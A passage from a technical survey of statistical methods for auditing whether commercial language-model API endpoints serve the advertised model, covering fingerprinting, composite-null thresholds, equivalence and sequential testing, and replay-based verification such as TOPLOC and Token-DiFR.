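where $p$ is the probability of the leading token, $T$ is the temperature, and $\delta$ is how much a change to the model moves the gap between the two logits. SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio. At an exact tie, $p$ is one half at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. If one token leads, $p(1-p)$ shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the ratio falls to zero.

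For example, suppose a change moves the gap between two tied tokens by 0.01. At temperature 1, the favored token's chance of being sampled rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is practically invisible. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 50% to 73%. If the gap had started at 0.1 at that lower temperature, the more likely token would have been sampled more than 99.9% of the time both before and after the change.

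To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer. On nine small open models, 20,000 prompts yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, or 0.5% to 6%. Cooper and colleagues found a logit gap below 0.1 at 1% of positions, which is in line with this range.

The theory treats the answer to a border input as a fair draw between the tied tokens, but at temperature zero there is normally no random draw. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues attribute the ties they see to limited numerical precision and nondeterministic inference. Changes in server load probably move the logits back and forth across the tie. An endpoint with repeatable arithmetic would always give the same answer, so the method would have no variation to track.

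The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints (78%). Two of the others hid their reasoning, so the researchers could not see the first token. The cause is unclear for the rest, but one case suggests that serving conditions matter. An early search of Atlas Cloud's endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2 found no border inputs in 15,000 requests, while a later one found dozens in fewer than 2,000. Something about the endpoint had changed between the searches, though not necessarily the model.

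To test for a change, the auditor compares the set of tokens seen earlier with the set seen now. In its simplest form the test reports a change if any token appears in only one of them. Its false-positive rate is at most

$$k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_1} + k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{n_2}$$

for $k$ equally likely tokens, $n_1$ earlier answers and $n_2$ new ones. The researchers' experiments used 50 earlier answers and three new ones. With two tokens, this gives 25%, because three fair coin flips come up all heads or all tails a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the simple rule would flag an unchanged endpoint 76% of the time.

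The experiments therefore use a graded measure, the *total variation distance*, averaged over five prompts. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. With three new answers, an unchanged endpoint that splits its answers evenly between two tokens has an average distance of about 0.25. If the model changes and always returns one of those tokens, the distance becomes 0.5. In the laboratory, this measure gave an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Model equality testing at temperature zero reached 0.61 at a similar cost.

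Load can also change the distance. If lighter traffic at night changes an even split to 80–20, the average distance rises from 0.25 to about 0.34 with no change to the model. When Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored commercial endpoints, they reported a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This rule filters out daily cycles but not a permanent move to other hardware.

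In their comparison across providers, a prompt that was a border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the odds of other prompts of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model. For endpoints with different models, the ratio was 1.07. Most border inputs evidently don't carry over between providers, as nearly all would if ties depended only on the model. Part of this may be because some of these providers also quantize their models, and because three tries can easily miss a tie. An auditor should therefore find border inputs on the endpoint that will be tested, not on a trusted copy.

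### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Bruckner's main test, published in July 2026, goes back to sampling at temperature 1 and compares how an endpoint distributes its one-word answers. Asked for a random number from 1 to 100, one model answered 42 all 30 times, while another favoured 47. The fingerprint combines 15 or 30 answers to each of 40 prompts, which cover ten such tasks in four languages.

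The distance between two fingerprints is the average *Jensen–Shannon divergence* over the prompts. For answer distributions $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_a p(a)\log_2\frac{p(a)}{m(a)} + \tfrac12\sum_a q(a)\log_2\frac{q(a)}{m(a)}.$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The auditor accepts an endpoint if its distance from the reference fingerprint is below a threshold. Bruckner summarizes accuracy with the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the test rejects honest endpoints as often as it accepts different models. This rate was 7.3% with all 40 prompts and 10.6% with eight prompts, which take about 120 one-word answers.

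To represent honest endpoints, Bruckner assigned each model's answers alternately to two halves, so that both covered the same period. Both halves also came from the same mix of providers, so the 7.3% includes sampling error and some noise between requests, but hardly any constant offset. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests resellers of 16 models, similarly counts a false positive only when the test rejects an endpoint that serves the claimed model under the reference configuration.

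Auditing is harder when the reference fingerprint comes from a different provider than the one being tested. OpenRouter had sent requests for 31 models to more than one provider, which gave Bruckner 34 pairs to compare.

| What Bruckner compared | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model at two providers | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

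Most of the 0.140 is chance difference between small samples. Changing the provider adds to it, and the AUC falls from 0.971 to 0.880. If the auditor set the threshold so that only 5% of different models passed, 10 of the 34 provider pairs (29%) would fail.

Whether 29% is a false-positive rate depends on what those providers were running. Bruckner regards the ten pairs as the kind of deployment the method should flag, but also lists harmless explanations such as updated weights and permitted quantization. Nobody outside the companies knows which explanation applies to which pair. The experiment shows that a threshold based on one deployment does not carry over to another, but not how much of the difference came from honest serving choices.

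### Which noise affects which test?

The table separates constant offsets from noise that varies between requests. For the two methods that track an endpoint over time, an offset matters only when it changes.

| Test | Noise between requests | Constant offset |
|---|---|---|
| Exact greedy matching | Causes false alarms | Causes false alarms |
| Model equality testing | Sampling swamps it | Causes false alarms with enough samples or a sensitive prompt |
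| Rank-based uniformity test | Sampling swamps it | Causes false alarms with enough prompts |
| Log probabilities against a copy | Averages out | Causes false alarms |
| Log-probability tracking | Averages out unless it follows a pattern | Cancels until the provider changes its hardware or software |
| B3IT | The method needs it, but a lasting change in load can look like a new model | Cancels until the provider changes its hardware or software |
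| One-word fingerprints | Sampling swamps it | Can cause false alarms when the reference comes from another provider |

None of these tests is designed to avoid both kinds of noise. Model equality testing and the rank-based test come closest when the auditor uses few samples and ordinary prompts, but only because they are then too coarse to detect small differences, whatever the cause. With 250 answers, model equality testing flagged the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B 8% of the time and the unaltered model 5% of the time. The auditor can detect the 8-bit copy more often by collecting more answers, but this also makes an honest endpoint on a different engine or GPU more likely to fail.

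## How should a threshold be set when honest endpoints differ?

Collecting more answers reveals honest differences as well as dishonest ones, so the auditor has to decide which differences are acceptable and set the threshold above them.

### Why exact equality fails as data grow

An invented example shows what goes wrong. An auditor replays an endpoint's answers through a trusted copy and counts the tokens on which the two disagree. When the auditor tests the copy against itself, rounding noise makes it disagree on 1% of tokens. The auditor wants a false-positive rate of 1%. If tokens are independent, the number of disagreements in $n$ tokens roughly follows a bell curve, and 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. The threshold is therefore

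$$\tau = np_0 + 2.33\sqrt{np_0(1-p_0)}, \qquad p_0 = 0.01,$$

which comes to 17.3 disagreements in 1,000 tokens and 123 in 10,000.

Suppose an honest endpoint runs the same model on other hardware and disagrees with the copy on 1.5% of tokens. In 1,000 tokens it produces 15 disagreements on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. The threshold is 0.6 standard deviations above that average, so the test flags the endpoint about 27% of the time. In 10,000 tokens the average is 150 and the standard deviation is 12.2. The threshold is then 2.2 standard deviations below the average, so the test flags the endpoint about 99% of the time.

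As the auditor collects more tokens, the allowance for chance shrinks as a share of the total. The threshold falls from 1.73% to 1.23% and continues toward 1%, while the honest endpoint's rate stays at 1.5%. Even an endpoint at 1.01% would eventually fail, although the auditor would need about five million tokens for a 50% chance of flagging it.

Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, describe a general weakness of testing for exact equality: two real distributions are practically never identical, so the test will always reject the null if the sample is large enough.

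When honest endpoints differ enough, a test for exact equality will flag them even with a small sample. Fang and colleagues ran five models in six deployments each, varying the role prompt, the temperature and the use of retrieved documents. Model equality testing, whose null hypothesis is exact equality, caught all 60 substitutions but also flagged 29 of the 30 honest set-ups, so a flag was almost no evidence of substitution.

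### Setting the threshold at the worst honest configuration

The usual remedy is the composite null. The auditor lists the configurations $C$ that count as honest and requires the false-positive rate to stay below a level $\alpha$ for every one of them:

$$\max_{c \in C} P(\text{flag} \mid c) \le \alpha.$$

The auditor measures the test statistic under each honest configuration, finds the threshold that each would need alone, and uses the highest. If the hardware with 1.5% disagreement is the worst honest configuration in the example, the threshold at 10,000 tokens rises from 123 to 178.

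The table shows the price, assuming a substitute model that disagrees with the copy on 2% of tokens.

| | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Honest endpoint at 1.5% flagged, equality threshold | 27% | 99% |
| Honest endpoint at 1.5% flagged, composite threshold | 1% | 1% |
| Substitute at 2% caught, equality threshold | 73% | practically 100% |
| Substitute at 2% caught, composite threshold | 19% | 94% |

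More data can make up for the loss of power against this substitute, but not against one at or below 1.5%, which the test will flag at most 1% of the time at any sample size. Detecting a substitute just above that limit takes a lot of data. At 1.6%, the test needs about 150,000 tokens to reach 80% power.

The composite threshold also lets some providers cheat without exceeding it. A provider on the same kind of hardware as the auditor starts with a disagreement rate of 1%, so it could send 12.5% of requests to a cheaper model that disagrees on 5% of tokens before its overall rate reaches 1.5%.

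Using the highest threshold is safer than mixing the configurations together and setting one threshold for the mixture. In an equal mixture of 20 configurations, a 5% false-positive rate could mean that one configuration fails every audit and the other 19 never fail. (For replay, Karvonen and colleagues pool scores from several GPU types.)

Gao and colleagues used a composite null with two members, FP32 and FP16, in their audit of Llama endpoints. They tested each endpoint against both formats and flagged it only if both p-values were below $\alpha$. They prove that this rule flags an honest endpoint with probability at most $\alpha$. If the endpoint matches the FP16 copy, the FP16 p-value is below $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$, and also requiring a low FP32 p-value cannot raise the probability of a flag. The same argument works for any number of configurations, but a substitute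 is then flagged only if it can be distinguished from all of them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces power.

An auditor can allow any difference up to a fixed distance instead of listing configurations. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this for the toxicity of a model's answers. They based their strictest tolerance on the distance they measured when they changed only the sampling parameters of Llama 3 8B, which was 0.0038 on their scale. A version of the model tuned to refuse less was 0.076 away from the original, 20 times as far. At the strictest tolerance, the test detected all five of their fine-tuned models every time, but it missed more of them as the tolerance grew.

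Fang and colleagues try to keep honest endpoints from differing. They ask about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge and keep only the questions that the official endpoint answers consistently under several prompts and settings, whether or not the answer is correct. They then use an upper 99% confidence limit to bound how often that endpoint's answers still differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave inconsistent answers to about three of 224 questions (1.3%), which gives a limit of 4.4%. A reseller would need about 16 mismatches (7%) to fail the test. The limit covers uncertainty about the official endpoint's own rate but not differences between deployments, so the method relies on the choice of questions to keep those differences small. In the six-deployment comparison, it raised no false alarms in 30 honest set-ups and caught all 60 substitutions.

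### What does a pass prove?

At 1,000 tokens, the composite test in the example passes the 2% substitute 81% of the time, so a pass is weak evidence that the endpoint is honest. *Equivalence testing* reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the endpoint differs from the reference by at least some margin $\theta$, and the auditor approves the endpoint only if the data rule that out. If $D$ is the distance between the endpoint and the reference, the three designs compare as follows.

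| Design | Null hypothesis | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equality | $D = 0$ | The endpoint differs in some way |
| Tolerance | $D \le \theta$ | The endpoint differs by more than $\theta$ |
| Equivalence | $D \ge \theta$ | The endpoint differs by less than $\theta$ |

When an auditor has too little data, a tolerance test approves almost every endpoint and an equivalence test approves almost none. Suppose the auditor runs an equivalence test with a margin of 2% disagreement and accepts a 1% risk of approving an endpoint at that rate. With 1,000 tokens, the auditor can approve only endpoints with fewer than ten disagreements. An honest endpoint with a 1.5% disagreement rate would pass about 8% of the time with 1,000 tokens and about 92% of the time with 10,000.

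The simplest equivalence test is for quantities that can be positive or negative, such as an average difference in log probability. It uses two one-sided tests to show that the difference is below the margin $\theta$ and above $-\theta$. According to Liu and Gandy, this test often has low power. Their own tests compare whole distributions, using distances such as the maximum mean discrepancy. One version uses a normal approximation and wrongly declares too many pairs equivalent when the margin is small. The other uses resampling and controls that error, but has less power.

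They also propose setting the margin at the smallest difference that the test can detect with a chosen power. This is convenient, but it bases the margin on the test's sensitivity. The auditor still has to determine whether a difference of that size matters to customers in use.

### Why whole prompts are the unit

The percentages in the example assume that tokens are independent, but disagreements cluster in answers with many near-ties, so the true variation is larger than the formula gives. Suppose the 10,000 tokens come from 50 answers of 200 tokens, with a correlation of 0.01 between tokens in the same answer. The variance of the count is then $1 + 199 \times 0.01 \approx 3$ times as large, and the original threshold of 123 would flag the auditor's own copy about 9% of the time instead of 1%.

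The auditor can avoid this error by resampling whole prompts. The auditor draws 50 answers at random, with replacement, from the 50 honest ones, keeping each answer's tokens together, and computes the disagreement rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of these rates reflects any dependence among tokens in the same answer. Fang and colleagues use the same idea in their test for partial substitution, which sends up to ten questions per request and treats each request as one observation.

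An auditor who runs a thousand prompts on one server learns a lot about that server but nothing about how much honest deployments differ from one another.

### API-TAIL: a composite null on real endpoints

*API-TAIL*, from October 2026, uses a composite null to test for partial substitution on commercial endpoints that return only text. The reasoning is that honest settings such as temperature shift all the answers together, while a substitute adds a few answers that remain strange at any temperature.

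First, the auditor feeds each answer through a local copy of the advertised model and scores how surprising it is. The *surprisal* $s_t$ of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. Some surprise is normal, so the score subtracts the average surprisal $H_t$ that the model's own choices would have at that position. If $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal there, the score of an answer with $L$ tokens at temperature $T$ is

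$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{L} (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{L} \sigma_t^2}}.$$

In the earlier vocabulary with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%, the average surprisal is 0.83. Choosing the most likely token adds −0.42 to the sum, and choosing the least likely adds 1.58. If the model wrote the answer at temperature $T$, these contributions should roughly cancel, and $z$ should usually lie within a few units of zero.

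Second, the auditor tries every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one at which the scores of all the answers add up to nearly zero. This corrects for an unknown temperature and for much of the effect of other settings. Third, the auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.

The researchers set the threshold for that count using 16 to 19 configurations, depending on the model and the length of the answers. These include several temperatures, top-p and top-k cut-offs, a default system prompt, lower-precision weights, and five settings with presence or repetition penalties. For each configuration, they simulated 2,000 honest audits on a local copy and found the 95th percentile of the count. They used the highest of these values as the threshold, which ranged from 5 to 8 answers out of 200. A perfect bell curve would put only about 0.3 of 200 answers above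 3, so most of the threshold allows for honest text that doesn't fit the bell curve.

The test covered two advertised models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and a requested temperature of 0.5. Long answers had up to 400 tokens and used each provider's default sampling. The researchers treated 26 endpoints as honest, 17 for Qwen and nine for Gemma. In audits of 200 requests, the highest false-alarm rate for any honest Qwen endpoint was 3.5% on short answers and 0.2% on long ones. For Gemma, the highest rates were 0.3% on short answers and 6.9% on long ones. All four rates are below the 10% limit the study had set.

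That result depends on which endpoints the researchers included. They left out ten that used 4-bit weights, documented an added system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. Six of these served Gemma, and the test flagged five of the six in 13% to 53% of audits with long answers. The 26 endpoints they included are also a small sample. Even if these were drawn at random from similar honest providers, finding none above the limit would be compatible with about one such provider in ten exceeding it.

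The next table gives the power with 200 requests when the substitute answers 5%, 10% or 25% of them.

| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.09 / 0.33 / 0.73 | 0.19 / 0.69 / 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 0.11 / 0.42 / 0.78 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.07 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.23 / 0.73 / 0.98 | 0.74 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
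| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.29 / 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.76 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.29 / 0.89 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.56 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.54 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

Models from another developer are easy to detect, and the previous release of the same model is the hardest. Doubling the budget to 400 requests raises the power from 0.33 to 0.62 for the first row's short answers at 10% substitution. It does not help with the long answers of Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's own platform, where the power never exceeds 0.07 at any budget or substitution rate in the study. The same release from another provider is fairly easy to detect, so the serving settings must matter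 as well as the weights. A strict top-p on the developer's platform could explain the low power, because it would remove the unlikely tokens that the test relies on.

*API-TAIL* also recalibrated model equality testing and the rank-based uniformity test on the same pool. Both had zero power against 10% substitution in short answers. Their thresholds had to allow for every temperature and penalty in the pool, and those settings shift the overall distribution of answers more than substituting the model on one request in ten does. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the older tests, because the developers of a competing method adapted them and gave model equality testing only two answers per prompt. But model equality testing also had zero power in a separate check with ten answers per prompt and up to 25% substitution. Neither result shows how the tests would perform against an endpoint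 that always serves another model.

The adjustment for temperature accounts for much of the difference. When the researchers fixed the temperature at 1, their own test lost all its power in three of the four combinations of model and length. The method of fitting the temperature also matters. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, found almost the same temperatures but gave more weight to answers with more variable surprisal. Under some penalties and system prompts, it left honest answers above 3 more often. The threshold for long Qwen answers rose from 5 to 10, and the power fell from 0.69 to about 0.06.

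With the five penalty settings in the pool, the test flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer in 3.5% of short-answer audits. Without them, it flagged that endpoint in 26.9%. An auditor who did not know that the endpoint applies a penalty would have accused the model's developer of substitution in more than a quarter of audits. A composite null protects only the configurations in its pool, and sometimes not even those. The pool contained a default system prompt, but the test still flagged the endpoint with a different added prompt in most audits.

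### Matching the reference instead

An auditor who can query the developer's official endpoint can also make the reference match the conditions of the audit. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) shows that this matters in long conversations, because a model's answers drift as a conversation grows. When the threshold came from fresh conversations, a test based on random numbers flagged an honest Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of long conversations and an honest Gemma 3 27B in all of them. Model equality testing rejected each of nine honest models at least 55% of the time.

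Tian's remedy is to send the same conversation to the official endpoint several times and rank the reseller's reply among the answers. If the reseller is honest and uses the same settings, its reply is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The auditor can therefore work out the false-positive rate from the ranking alone, without a pool of configurations or a fitted threshold. One reply can't provide much evidence. With four official answers, an honest reply comes last one time in five, so a single-turn test at the 5% level can catch a substitute at most 25% of the time. The auditor therefore combines the ranks from several turns.

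With four turns and 16 official answers, the test flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions and caught 81% of sessions in which a cheaper model had taken over partway through. An audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about $0.45.

The score that ranks the replies still determines which differences count. In trials with open models, Tian changed the temperature, top-p, system prompt or weight precision of honest endpoints. One score, from a classifier trained to recognise models, flagged 0% to 14% of those sessions. Another, based on the model's own probabilities, flagged every session with a changed temperature. The second score would suit a contract that fixes the temperature, but would be unfair to a provider that had promised only the model.

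### Most endpoints may be honest

Even with a well-chosen threshold, the share of flags that are right depends on how common substitution is. Suppose five of 100 endpoints substitute, the false-positive rate is 5% and the power is 70%. The test will flag 3.5 of the dishonest endpoints on average and 4.75 of the 95 honest ones, so only 42% of its flags will be right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of endpoints is dishonest, the share of correct flags is

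$$\frac{\pi \times \text{power}}{\pi \times \text{power} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false-positive rate}}.$$

Estimates of $\pi$ vary widely between markets. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) checked 96 endpoints of open models on OpenRouter and found one clear substitution and two unresolved cases. If one of the 96 were dishonest, about 13% of the flags from the test above would be correct, and if three were, 31% would be. Among the unofficial resellers that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues studied, 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint check. If all 11 were dishonest, 92% of the same test's flags would be correct.

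A false-positive rate also has to be measured well enough to use in this formula. Fang and colleagues report no false positives in 16 trials against unchanged endpoints, and none in 28 later ones. No false positives in 44 trials is still compatible with a true rate of almost 7%. At that rate, if five endpoints in 100 were dishonest, more than half of the endpoints flagged would be honest, even if the test caught every substitute. Very low rates can't be measured directly, so *IMMACULATE* has to extrapolate them.

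Testing the flagged endpoints again helps if chance caused the false alarms. In the example with 100 endpoints, a second independent test would leave about 2.5 dishonest endpoints and 0.2 honest ones, so 91% of the remaining flags would be right. Retesting helps much less if the cause is a constant offset, because the same honest endpoints will tend to fail again. False alarms seem to be concentrated in a few endpoints. For short Qwen answers in *API-TAIL*, the developer's endpoint had a false-alarm rate of 3.5% and one other had 1.7%, while none of the remaining 15 exceeded 0.4%.

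Statistical corrections for testing many endpoints have the same limitation. Parikh compared each endpoint with other providers of the same model and applied the *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction, which limits the expected share of false flags. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times $0.05/m$, and flags that endpoint and all those before it. This flagged 22 endpoints. If honest endpoints matched exactly, about one of the 22 should be a false flag. Yet 18 gave answers closest to those of the model they claimed to serve. The correction removed flags due to chance but kept those due to real differences, even those a customer would not care about.

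### Testing the same endpoint again and again

An auditor who monitors an endpoint over time faces a similar problem. A weekly test with a 5% false-positive rate has a 93% chance of flagging an honest endpoint at least once a year, if the weeks are independent. At the 3.5% rate of Qwen's developer, the chance is still 84%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the allowed error by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues did this when they tested endpoints on three sets of prompts, using a level of 0.01/3 for each. For 52 weekly tests and a total error of 5%, the level would be about 0.001 a week. The auditor then needs a higher threshold, which reduces the test's power every week.

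*Testing by betting*, which Richter and colleagues use, lets the auditor check the results at any time. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets against the null, at odds that give no expected profit if the null is true. If $W_t$ is the money after $t$ bets, a result called Ville's inequality says that under the null

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time}\right) \le \alpha.$$

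The auditor can therefore flag the endpoint as soon as the money reaches 100, with a total false-positive rate of at most 1% no matter how long the monitoring lasts.

In the invented example, the auditor could bet on a 2% substitute against the worst honest rate of 1.5%. Each disagreement multiplies the money by $0.02/0.015 = 1.33$, and each agreement multiplies it by $0.98/0.985 = 0.995$. For an honest endpoint at 1.5%, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. For the substitute, the money reaches 100 after about 6,000 tokens on average.

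This freedom makes short audits much less likely to detect a change. When Tian applied a betting method to the ranking test with four turns, detection fell from 82% to 9%. In long monitoring, the bets usually lose money while the endpoint is honest. After 100,000 honest tokens at 1.5%, the auditor in the example would typically have about $e^{-70}$ units left. If the provider then switched to the 2% model, the auditor would need almost another 100,000 tokens to reach 100 units. Starting again each month avoids this delay, but every restart is a new test with its own chance of a false alarm.

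The reference can also go out of date. In an early run, Tian collected the official answers two to four days after the replies under audit, and the test rejected three of 24 honest sessions. This is weak evidence, since a test at the 5% level would reject three or more about 12% of the time by chance. Tian still recommends collecting both within the same minute, and repeating the audit if the provider updates the model partway through.

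## How much does replaying the computation on a trusted copy help?

When an advertised model's weights are public, an auditor can replay an endpoint's finished answer through the reference implementation in one forward pass. The logits at each position depend only on the tokens before it, so this pass gives the logits the reference implementation would have computed at every step while generating the same answer.

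Replaying an answer costs less than generating it, because replay uses only prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times decode throughput. At a few dollars per million tokens, replaying 10,000 tokens costs a few cents.

The reference logits alone are not enough to tell whether the provider substituted another model. At temperature 1, an honest provider will choose a token with 9% probability 9% of the time, so an unlikely token is not evidence of substitution. An auditor who wants to learn more than the text's average likelihood needs either the random numbers used to sample each token or some of the intermediate values that the provider's model computed.

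### Comparing activations

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), an early method that dates from 2024, avoids the full replay. The provider sends a compressed version of the model's last-layer activations, and the user feeds it to a small network trained to recover facts about the prompt, such as which words it contains, from the advertised model's activations. If the network succeeds, the provider probably ran the right model. The check wrongly rejected honest providers on 3.49% of prompts on average and accepted smaller models on fewer than 3%.

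*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the activations directly with those from a replay. Once every 32 tokens, the provider records the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Changing the order of additions alters large values proportionally less than small ones, which often result from big numbers nearly cancelling. Ong and colleagues checked this at the 2,048th token of 2,000 answers from an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The exponents of the 128 largest activations agreed between generation and replay 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 activations.

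The record is a polynomial through all 128 points. It takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space for the full activations. The auditor finds the 128 largest activations in the trusted copy and reads the provider's value for each one from the polynomial. If a position was not on the provider's list, the polynomial returns an arbitrary number, which will usually have the wrong exponent. An answer fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, the auditor also compares the remaining digits, and the answer fails if the mean difference is more than 10 steps or the median is more than 8.

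| What differed between provider and auditor | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs (honest) | At most 20 |
| Attention kernel (honest) | At most 28 |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

The worst honest result, 28, also occurred when both sides used the same attention kernel, so it probably comes from the difference between decode and prefill.

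Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. (Like Sun and colleagues, they treat a pass as the positive result, so their false negatives are false alarms.) However, Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the errors in these same honest runs, which partly explains the lack of false alarms. Each GPU comparison also used only 400 prompts. Even with thresholds fixed in advance, no false alarms in 400 prompts would be compatible with a true rate of 0.7%. *VeriLLM* (2025), which also checks a provider's computation against tolerances, reports a false-positive rate of 1.9%, with honest runs that include different platforms. Tightening one of its four thresholds raises the rate to 5.2%, and loosening the same threshold lowers it only to 1.4%.

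A single set of thresholds for every model has to allow for the noisiest one. When Ong and colleagues had the provider and auditor run the same model, at most 8 exponents differed for the quietest model and 19 for the noisiest. A change that tripled the quietest model's count would still pass. The researchers acknowledge that the margin between bf16 and 8-bit inference is small, and that telling them apart may require the same hardware and attention kernel on both sides. Karvonen and colleagues later judged the fixed thresholds unsuccessful for small changes such as quantization. But when they calibrated a classifier for each model on the same kind of record, it detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens, so the weakness lies in the universal threshold rather than in the record.

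Activation records also can't prove how the provider chose its tokens. A provider could write the answer with a small model, run the finished text through the large one, and send the large model's activations, which would pass every comparison. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing, because the provider still has to run the correct model. But by their estimate of prefill speed, that run takes only a fifth to a third as much compute time as decoding, so a provider could still save compute time if its small model were fast enough.

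### Replaying the random draw

If the auditor knows the seed, the replay can include the random draw. Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, runs the Gumbel-Max sampler on the trusted copy's logits with the provider's seed. Let $t^*$ be the provider's token and $\hat t$ the token that the copy would have chosen. With logits $z$ and random terms $g$, the gap between them is

$$\delta = \left(z_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}\right) - \left(z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}\right).$$

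The gap is the copy's score for its own token minus its score for the provider's token, so it is zero when the tokens match. Suppose the copy's combined scores are 3.20 for A, 3.19 for B and 1.50 for C. An honest provider whose logits differ slightly might return B, for a gap of 0.01. Returning C would give a gap of 1.70, which rounding rarely causes. If the copy's top-k or top-p setting excludes the provider's token, the gap is infinite.

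To keep such tokens from dominating, the method caps each gap and averages the result over many tokens:

$$\text{score} = \min(\delta, \Delta_{\max}).$$

Without the cap, one honest token with a gap of 9 would count as much as 900 tokens with a gap of 0.01. Karvonen and colleagues set the cap, $\Delta_{\max}$, using honest calibration data. A cap at the 99.9th percentile of gaps generally worked well for detecting quantization, and choosing the right cap could reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five.

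Tests that use only average likelihood are easier to game than seed-matched ones, because many texts have the same average likelihood but very few follow from a given seed.

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the larger mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 prompts in up to 512 tokens each. The reference implementation was vLLM on one H200. The honest variants used four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or Hugging Face's software on an H200. Each misconfigured variant changed one setting, such as the weight precision, KV cache precision, temperature or seed.

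Karvonen and colleagues report an overall AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens. They also report an AUC restricted to false-positive rates below 1%, which converts to the average power over that range. The next table gives this average power for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

| Tokens | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit KV cache | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
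| 100 | 99% | 59% | 8% | 0% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The test needs this many tokens because most of them match even when the provider runs the model differently. The model is often nearly certain of the next token, so 85% of tokens matched even when the provider used the wrong seed, and 96% matched with an 8-bit KV cache.

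A real audit would probably need more tokens than the table shows. Karvonen and colleagues drew each batch at random from all the answers, so a batch of 300 tokens came from a few hundred different prompts. Disagreements cluster within answers, so 300 consecutive tokens from one answer would provide less evidence. They also assigned tokens to the training and test sets individually, so both sets include tokens from the same answers.

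The average gap misses some faults. A temperature of 1.1 produces so many small gaps and so few large ones that its average is below that of an honest A100, though the average surprise of the text did reveal this change. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug in which the sampler picked one of the top two tokens at random 1% of the time. The average gap could not separate this bug from honest noise, but when they set all but the largest gaps to zero, 10,000 tokens were enough to detect it every time. They recommend running several such detectors in parallel, which means the auditor has to divide the allowed false-positive rate among them.

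The auditor must also use the provider's sampling algorithm. Some software replaces Gumbel-Max with *inverse-CDF sampling*, which lines up the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number and picks the token whose interval contains that number. A small change in one token's probability then shifts the intervals of every later token. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) measured how often two implementations with the same seed chose different tokens, counting only positions where more than one token was possible. With honest bf16 arithmetic, they disagreed at 1.55% of positions under Gumbel-Max and 3.73% under inverse-CDF sampling. With 8-bit weights on one side, the rates were 3.88% and 8.06%.

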